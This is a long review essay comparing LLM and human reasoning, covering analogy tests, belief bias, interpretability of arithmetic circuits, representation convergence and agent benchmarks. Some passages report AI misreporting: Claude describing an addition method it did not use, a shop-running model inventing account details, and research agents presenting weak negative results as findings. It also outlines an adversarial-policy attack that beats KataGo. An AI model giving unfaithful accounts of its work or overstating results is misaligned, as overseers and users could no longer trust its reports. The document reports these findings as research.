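Experiments on analogies, unlike those on arithmetic, compare machines with people. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees that a b c d has become a b c e and must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average student on most problems of this type, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. *Response* (2023) replied that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data, and reported tests of it on altered problems.

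In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test, giving 263 people and three GPT models the original problems and versions with invented alphabets. If e and m swap places, for example, the alphabet runs a b c d m f g h i j k l e n, and so on. Then a b c d becomes a b c m, and i j k l should become i j k e. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will write i j k m.

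On simple problems, people's accuracy stayed high when the alphabet was scrambled or replaced with symbols, while the models' accuracy fell sharply. The models could usually identify the next letter in the new alphabet, so they could follow the new order. On harder problems, which combined several changes, people and models both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, so the contrast was weaker.

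Lewis and Mitchell found similar contrasts between people and models in other tasks. In puzzles with a grid of digits, moving the blank from the bottom right corner to another cell made the models perform much worse but did not affect people. Replacing the digits with symbols affected neither, which shows that not every departure from familiar material reduced the models' performance. In story analogies, the order of the answer options influenced the models' choices but not people's.

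Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) disputed Lewis and Mitchell's interpretation in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, presenting evidence that language models can solve problems with scrambled alphabets too. Lewis and Mitchell had also tested only three older models, none of them reasoning models, using simple prompts without step-by-step reasoning, so their results don't show what LLMs in general can do. According to the review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3 matched people in another analogy experiment in which GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. Reasoning models later succeeded on ARC-AGI-2, so a general inability to draw analogies is unlikely to explain the early failures.

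### The Go program and the encircled group

A program can play the board game Go far better than any human and still have a flaw that a much weaker player can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a new program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it lost to human amateurs.

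The opposing program won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. An amateur who saw the ring being surrounded would have defended it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

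KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2024 follow-up by members of the same group, tested three defences: this one, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

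The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machine. The attacking program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and nobody has searched a human champion for blind spots so thoroughly. A champion would also learn from the first defeat, while the copy could not. But Pelrine could use the trap without a computer once he knew it, and people don't need special training to see that a ring is under attack. KataGo had evidently not learned the concept of a surrounded group as human players understand it, even though its judgement in ordinary games was better than theirs.

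### Believable conclusions

People also let what they already know interfere with their reasoning, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept the argument that all roses need water and all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers. They accept it because the conclusion is true, but the premises don't support it. Replacing "flowers" with "cacti" makes the fault obvious.

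Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people and several LLMs on three kinds of logic problem in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). Both groups reasoned more accurately when the logical answer agreed with common knowledge. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to answer. But in the Wason selection task, where participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, people did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes.

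Wu and colleagues had found the same effect earlier. When they rewrote logic problems so that the premises contradicted common sense, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.8 to 74.1 per cent. All the models they tested were also right more often when the truth of the conclusion matched the correct answer. Wu and colleagues took the fall as a sign that models lack fully general reasoning, while Lampinen and colleagues saw a similar effect as a way that models resemble people. Both can be right, since human reasoning isn't fully general in this sense either.

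Newer models can set their knowledge aside when the task is simple. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asked models the same questions about tables before and after some of the facts in them were altered. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy on the altered tables when it only had to read one cell. When the questions required it to combine tables or reason for longer, it lost 10 points at the middle level of difficulty and 19 at the highest. Stronger models followed long chains of reasoning better, but they were still less accurate on the altered tables.

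Belief bias may have different causes in people and LLMs. One common explanation of the human bias is that people quickly judge the conclusion before they have reasoned through the argument. An LLM may favour a believable conclusion because true sentences are more common than false ones in its training text. An experiment that measures only answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Centaur and the two-step task

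In July 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, in *Nature* as a step towards a unified theory of human thought. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, kept its parameters fixed and trained a small set of additional ones.

Much of the argument about Centaur concerns one experiment, the two-step task. A player chooses one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The player then chooses one of two aliens, each with a chance of handing over treasure that changes slowly.

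Suppose rocket A makes one of its rare flights to B's usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever worked will choose A again, while one who plans will choose B, because B is more likely to go there. Most people mix the two strategies, and some lean strongly toward one. In simulated games, Centaur produced a similar spread of habit and planning. It also predicted people's choices when the experimenters replaced the rockets with magic carpets.

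*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tries to show that ordinary language models can predict these choices nearly as well. The researchers gave five such models a document about the task's rewards but did not train them on human choices. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to each choice a person made, so lower is better. The last column converts the score back into a typical probability.

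| Predictor | Score | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the document | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with the document | 0.55 | 58% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Tossing a coin | 0.69 | 50% |

Centaur did significantly better than four of the models, but its difference from Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant. The test was approximate because the LAPITHS researchers estimated probabilities for these five models by asking each one the same question 150 times, while Binz and colleagues read Centaur's probabilities directly from the network.

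A control experiment in the paper weakens the result further. When the researchers removed information about the current round's reward from the document, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, almost the same as the score from tossing a coin. Players learn the reward only after choosing, so the ordinary models had apparently relied on information that the people didn't have.

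Even a perfect tie would not have proved that good predictions don't require a human-like process, because nobody knows in enough detail how GPT-5.1 makes these predictions. Proving it would take a rival system that is known to work differently, such as a table of past choices.

The paper's more basic criticism, which does not depend on the tie, is that developers trained Centaur to match human choices, so a good match shows that the training worked. Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in people's response times, compared with 75 per cent for Llama. But people generally take longer over uncertain choices, so a model that predicts the choices well should predict the times too. Centaur's success without proper instructions, described earlier, is stronger evidence against a human-like process.

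The debate over brain scans is similar. Binz and colleagues predicted participants' brain activity from the activity inside Centaur, and found that the extra training improved the predictions. The LAPITHS researchers had language models invent activity levels for 14 brain regions, and report that these also resembled the scans. But their instructions included a sample set of levels, which may explain much of the resemblance.

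A psychologist could still use Centaur's predictions to decide which experiment to run next, but the model's accuracy does not explain how people make choices.

### Matching answers, errors and processes

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives Centaur separate scores from 0 to 1 on the two-step task. Centaur gets 0.93 for predicting choices and 1 for reproducing the human pattern of less-than-ideal play, but only 0.17 for working as people are thought to work. It keeps earlier events available but has no human-like limit on memory. In the researchers' view, it also lacks step-by-step learning from rewards and an explicit calculation of where each rocket is likely to go.

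The researchers give Centaur a low grade based on its design, because its internal numbers stay fixed during the task. A defender could contest this judgement, since Centaur can still respond to earlier rewards, which are included in the text it receives. Whether it calculates where the rockets will go depends on its internal workings, which can't be determined from a description of its architecture.

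The sum 27 + 36 in base 9 shows why the three findings are separate. One solver adds the columns and carries at nine. Another converts the numbers to decimal, adds 25 and 33 to get 58, and converts that back to 64. They reach the same answer by different processes. Two solvers who both write 63 have made the same error, but one may have missed the words "base 9" while the other read them and then carried at ten out of habit. An experimenter could distinguish them by printing the instruction in large type, which should help only the solver who missed it.

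Models vary in this way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints several answers to 66 + 50 in base 7. One reaches the correct 146 by adding the columns, and another by converting to decimal (48 + 35 = 83) and back. A third wrongly gives 116, the sum if 66 and 50 are read as decimal numbers.

Differences between the errors people and machines make are evidence that they use different processes, but only weak evidence that one of them isn't reasoning. Letter-string problems have no single correct answer, and Lewis and Mitchell marked them by the answers that Webb and his co-authors had judged correct. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that 38.59 per cent of people's errors in that study came from applying an alternative rule. For instance, someone who decides that the last letter always becomes e has reasoned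 to a rule that fits the example, even though their answer is marked wrong.

A mistake on one version of a task also does not show that a correct answer on another came from memory. GPT-4's score on base-9 addition rose from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent with examples, so its earlier errors did not show that it lacked the steps needed. Evidence of recitation has to be more specific, such as wrong answers that would have been right under the original rule, or accuracy that drops whenever the wording is rare. Even then, the same system may recite one answer and work out the next. To find out which it did for a given answer, researchers have to trace the calculation inside the model, because the steps it writes down may not be the ones that produced the answer.

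## How models compute their answers internally

Tracing a calculation is easier in a neural network than in a brain, because researchers can record and change every number inside the network while it runs. These numbers, called activations, have no labels, and even a modest language model produces hundreds of thousands of them for each token. Researchers usually begin by looking for a pattern in the activations that varies with something in the input, such as whether a number is even. The model may not use that pattern, so they then delete it (ablation) or replace it with activations from another run (activation patching) and check whether the answer changes. For example, they could save a model's activations for the 20 in 20 + 5 and substitute them for those of the 30 while it computes 30 + 5. If the answer changes from 35 to 25, those activations carried the first number.

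### Addition by rotation

The clearest case of an unfamiliar method involves modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 plus 8 is 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on sums of this kind and worked out how they reached their answers. The networks turn numbers into angles:

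1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240.
2. Together they make 450 degrees.
3. A full turn is 360 degrees, so 450 points the same way as 90.
4. Dividing 90 by 30 gives 3.

To add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, most people would add the numbers and then subtract 12. Adding them as rotations around a circle makes the subtraction unnecessary, because a full turn ends where it began.

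The network represents an angle by the position of the tip of an imaginary clock hand, one unit long. At 7 o'clock the tip is 0.87 below the centre and 0.50 to the left. At 8 o'clock it is 0.50 below and 0.87 to the left. Two formulas from school trigonometry combine these positions:

height of the tip = (−0.87 × −0.50) − (−0.50 × −0.87) = 0

distance to the right = (−0.50 × −0.50) + (−0.87 × −0.87) = 1, after rounding

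The new tip is level with the centre and one unit to the right, which is 3 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer by how closely its angle matches the hand's. With a single hand, the correct answer, 3, scores 1 and its neighbour 4 scores 0.87, which leaves little margin for error. If the network adds the scores from another hand that turns five times as fast, 3 gets 2, 4 gets 0, and no wrong answer gets more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' main network worked with 113 numbers instead of 12 and used five hands. When they deleted the activity at those five speeds, the network did no better than chance. Deleting the activity at all other speeds instead slightly improved its performance.

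The network trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums. After about 1,400 passes through them, it had memorised the answers but still failed on the other 70 per cent. It developed the rotation method gradually over the next 8,000 passes. Training penalised large internal numbers, and because rotation needs smaller ones than memorisation, the network eventually dropped the memorised answers and got almost every new sum right. A test that used only the training sums would have missed the change, since the network answered those correctly before and after.

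The method seems alien partly because of how the researchers set up the task. The network received each number as a separate symbol with no digits, so it had no columns to add. Training settings matter too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different settings led to different circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a calculation) for the same task, but argues that these circuits share one abstract algorithm.

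### Circles inside language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something similar in three models trained on ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models added numbers below 100 with 77 to 98 per cent accuracy. Each model represents a number roughly as a point on a helix. The number's position along a line gives its size, and its positions on four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, 27 and 37 share a position because they end in the same digit.

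Adding 27 and 36 on that circle works as it does on the clock, with 36 degrees for each unit. The 7 gives 252 degrees and the 6 gives 216, for a total of 468. After subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees, this leaves 108, the angle for 3, which is the last digit of 63.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's real activations with values calculated from the helix. In GPT-J, these values raised the correct answer's score 86 per cent as much as the real activations did, compared with 37 per cent for values from an ordinary smooth curve. But they could not find how the model combines two helices into one, which is the central step. They cite an earlier argument by Nikankin and colleagues that LLMs add using many rules of thumb held in separate neurons, and accept that rotation may be only one of several methods working together.

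A model can represent something as a circle without calculating by going round it. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they moved activations from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered 14, sometimes 114, and never a month. The addition does use circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10, which suits decimal numbers, rather than every 12. The same 28 neurons do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

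The experiment also showed where some of the model's mistakes occurred. Llama often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues took the activations from month questions it had got wrong and inserted them into addition problems, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this case) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, which its answers alone could not have shown.

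### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of it out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They traced how the features in the copy influenced one another, then tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

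When Claude adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once:

| Path | What the features respond to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Exact | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

One path estimates the sum at about 92 and the other works out that it ends in 5, so Claude answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. People also memorise the sums of single digits and make rough estimates, but the method taught in school goes from right to left and carries a 1, which neither path does.

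The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995, the year volume 36 appeared. The feature helps Claude predict 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. If Claude had only memorised the reference, it would not need an addition feature to predict the year.

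Recall and calculation can also contribute to the same answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates features for Texas and then answers Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so Claude was using the intermediate step. But they also found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the path through Texas.

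When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its features were the same as before and showed no sign of this procedure. They explain that Claude learned to add and to explain addition by different processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text.

People also have poor access to much of their own thinking. We recognise a friend's face without being able to say how, and fluent speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state. Someone doing written arithmetic usually knows when they carry a 1, but a person who gets 95 almost at once, perhaps by adding 35 and 60, might still describe the school method if asked. Claude's wrong explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is unlike us. It is better evidence that a model's account of its reasoning needs checking, especially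 if the account comes after the answer. Steps that a model writes before answering can at least affect the answer, because they become part of its input.

### Concepts a model can report

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), found a division in Claude between what it can report and what it can't. The study compared this division with global workspace theory, an influential but disputed account of the brain. According to the theory, many specialised processes run outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can use. The workspace holds only a little information at a time.

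To look for something similar, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations affects the chance that the model will produce each word, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a pattern for each word. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical object that describes these small effects.

In one test, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" was active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, swapping the hidden concept produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in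 that order, which is the order in which a person would calculate them.

Other abilities don't depend on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the strongest of the word patterns across most of the middle of the network, Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less if it could write out its working, just as people need to hold less in mind when they have paper.

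These similarities are functional. The brain's workspace is thought to depend on signals travelling back and forth between regions, whereas a transformer passes activations through its layers in one direction for each token. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate specialised processors competing for access to a workspace. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

The result partly follows from the method, because a tool that looks for words a model might say will find patterns connected with what the model can report. The effects on silent reasoning are more informative because the tool did not guarantee them. About 25 word patterns were typically active at once, accounting for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. If the workspace account is right, Claude's two-path addition may belong to the large remainder that Claude can't describe. The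 tool could also miss parts of the workspace, since it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Convergence between networks and brains

Machine thinking may be less alien than its unusual methods make it seem if different networks and brains all represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learns from images and another from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, images and text are both partial views of one reality, and better models come closer to that reality's underlying structure.

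Researchers often test whether two networks organise items similarly by comparing each item's nearest neighbours. They might give photographs to a vision network and the captions to a language model, list the items that each network places closest to a given item, and count how many appear on both lists. A large overlap means, for example, that both networks place cats near dogs and vans near lorries. The overall layouts may still differ, such as in whether animals are closer to food or to vehicles.

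Tests from 2026 gave different results on how far the similarity extends. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the measurements for chance. Neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in a measure of overall layout disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself could have removed that growth, because it was applied to the highest score among many layers. They consider the question of overall convergence still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that broad patterns of relationships converge, including across the whole layout, but that the similarity weakens when the test also requires distances to match, so networks seem to differ more in the degree of similarity between things than in which things they represent as similar.

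Number representations are also partly similar across language models. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), different models all develop repeating patterns like those in the helix. But a simple calculation can use those patterns to separate numbers only in some models, depending on the training data, the network's design and how software splits numbers into tokens.

The comparisons with brains mostly concern vision. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined 162 networks and identified object features that many of them represent. The more of these shared features a network had, the more accurately it predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques (correlation 0.74) and human judgements (0.76). *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that vision networks whose activity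 was closer to human brain scans resembled one another more and performed better on new data.

These correlations show which networks are more brain-like than others, but the most brain-like of 162 networks can still differ greatly from a brain. Networks also learn from photographs that people chose to take, which may make the networks more like us than contact with the world alone would. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong claims of universality. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee, for instance, sees ultraviolet markings on flowers that are invisible to us.

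A model could represent a concept exactly as people do and still compute with it differently. Llama's internal representations of the months form a circle, like the hours on a clock face, but the model doesn't use that circle to add months.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier research that found it learned many human chess concepts early in training and reinvented human opening theory soon afterwards. This is stronger evidence of convergence than similarities between models trained on the same human writing. Chess may encourage convergence, though, because every player has the same rules and aim.

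In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had but people lacked. They extracted candidate concepts from its internal activity and chose chess positions that illustrated each one. Four of the world's top grandmasters then improved at solving these positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people don't yet have but can learn.

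Four players are a small sample, and solving selected positions is easier than using an idea in a game. AlphaZero may also have concepts that no person could learn, and the players' success with a few concepts doesn't rule that out. Still, the result shows that a concept can be new to every human expert without being beyond human understanding.

### How much remains unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of what happens inside Claude. Their copy of the model is imperfect, and it doesn't explain how the network selects which earlier tokens to use. An important step in finding the opposite of "small" depended on that selection, so their analysis could not show that step.

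The most complete explanations cover the smallest networks. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a one-layer transformer that did a single task, and they say that understanding larger models will require automated methods. GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B are far larger but still small by current standards. The workspace study used more capable models, but it identified a type of representation rather than tracing whole calculations. None of these studies explains how a reasoning model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

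Researchers choose tasks such as addition because the right answer is known and the steps are easy to check. The circuits found so far are therefore not a random sample of what models do, so researchers can't use them to estimate how much of a model's thinking resembles ours. They can still test whether a model used an intermediate step on a particular prompt. In one case, replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

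## The uneven abilities of current systems

The strongest models can solve research-level mathematics, though nobody has traced how they do it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. It also solved open problems in Epoch AI's Erdős set, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Solving an open problem is good evidence of more than recall, provided the solution wasn't already in a forgotten paper.

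Models of this kind do much worse at long stretches of ordinary work. Researchers call this uneven profile jagged. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* traces the word to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored, and describes a model that ran a small shop at Anthropic in 2025. The model sometimes made up its account details for a payment service, so customers couldn't pay. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked their cost, and it promised to wait by the shop in a navy blue blazer. Later models are more capable, but their failures at long tasks still look odd given their skill at mathematics.

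### Finishing a task on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June, has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim that follows the company's guidelines, match emailed receipts to charges in bank records, find an employee's details in an old report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives partway through. Software then checks the result against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average.

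Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June tests, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8 per cent. Epoch AI explains that a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent with an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would have an average partial score of 95 per cent but complete only 25 per cent of its tasks.

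On the tasks it did not complete, however, Opus 4.8 was on average a long way from finishing. Its completed tasks account for 20.6 points of its partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the remaining 79.4 per cent of tasks, so it earned about 43 per cent of the marks on those.

Completion also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 per cent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Many tasks that people found easy were hard for the agents. The agents lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived while they worked, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They rarely failed because they couldn't click the right button or write code. One agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files and ran out of space.

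Companies have since published higher scores. OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Steel.dev's leaderboard lists two systems above it.

| System | Reported | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 72.6% | Not given |
| Simular's agent | After June 2026 | 73.0% | 28.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

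Astra's 72.6 per cent includes partial credit, so it is weak evidence of how often the model finishes a task. Simular's agent has almost the same partial-credit score but completes barely more than a quarter of the tasks. Fable 5.1's 41.7 per cent would be double the June record, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. Completion rates have probably risen since June, but these figures don't show by how much.

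### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a way to measure how success depends on the length of a task:

1. People with the right skills do a set of tasks, and the time they take becomes each task's length.
2. The model tries the same tasks.
3. The researchers fit a curve to the model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

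The horizon measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, so a model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, so a user who wanted it to succeed four times out of five had to choose tasks less than a tenth as long. According to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5, released that August, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon had therefore more than doubled, while the 80 per cent horizon had grown by two minutes. The margins of error are wide, but these figures suggest that models can become able to complete much longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable.

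In METR's curve, each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Opus 4.5's odds rise from 1:1 on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes to 4:1 on tasks of 27 minutes. That is about 3.4 halvings, so each halving multiplies the odds by about 1.5. If the curve continued, the model would reach 90 per cent success on tasks of about 7 minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of about 7 seconds.

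The last of those figures is unreliable. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If 2 per cent of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model would seem to have a 99 per cent horizon of zero. The figures also don't show that people are more reliable than models. Showing that would require the same curve for individual people, who also fail at long tasks.

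The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the tasks used to measure the horizons cover only programming and AI research. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas METR notes that most work lasting months involves other people. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox thought that researchers had lost their way of measuring AI progress by early 2026, when the longest horizon reached 12 hours.

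*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reports on a set of evaluations that includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress remains exponential on some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker when a task needs judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

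A likely explanation for this unevenness is how the systems are trained. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer automatically, as it can for much of mathematics and programming. Nobody can check as quickly whether a new line of research was worth pursuing. If this is the main cause, a system's performance on a task depends more on how easily the results can be checked than on how hard the task is for people.

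### Research and paid work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tested research judgement directly. The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the two results as they would any submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

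The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to the ones the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats and continued the same research. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

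Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had done the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or harness is unlikely to explain them, though stronger models have come out since.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, draws on the company's extensive records of everyday research to estimate how often agents complete tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. For two-to-four-hour tasks, it rose from 23 to 46 per cent. About two-thirds of the longer tasks still needed human help in October.

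Agents' success rate varied with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds figures for broader categories between August and October, including 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

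Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) includes OpenAI's caveat that some of the improvement may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over. It also reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

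The newest models have also fallen short of a human colleague in tests outside OpenAI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its index of general capability.

### Continual learning, physical skill and data

Continual learning means keeping what one learns from experience and building on it. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the AGI Score, although a harness can partly compensate for this weakness, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had their instructions and reviews available for six days and still broke explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek a review. Since they already had this information, a larger memory alone might not have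 helped. Fox mentions that insiders have hinted at a breakthrough in continual learning during 2026, but doesn't predict one.

Physical skill is another ability that machines are commonly said to lack. In February, Chilson and Schwitzgebel listed manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes among the things that AI struggles with and people do effortlessly. There is now some evidence to the contrary. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, in November Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. This was a real job outside the laboratory, but it was only one task in a place laid out for it, and the figure doesn't show whether the same robot could clear a stranger's kitchen table.

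The third difference is the amount of data needed for learning. Someone who heard 20,000 words a day from birth would have heard about 146 million by the age of 20. Developers train LLMs on trillions of tokens, which is at least ten thousand times as many. This comparison slightly overstates how efficiently people learn, because children also learn from what they see and touch, and evolution had shaped their brains before they heard a word, whereas a network starts with random numbers.

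A model can need far more data than a person to acquire its general knowledge, but once trained, it can learn a new task from as little experience as a person needs, or less. Astra, for example, learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people took.

### The case against a single scale

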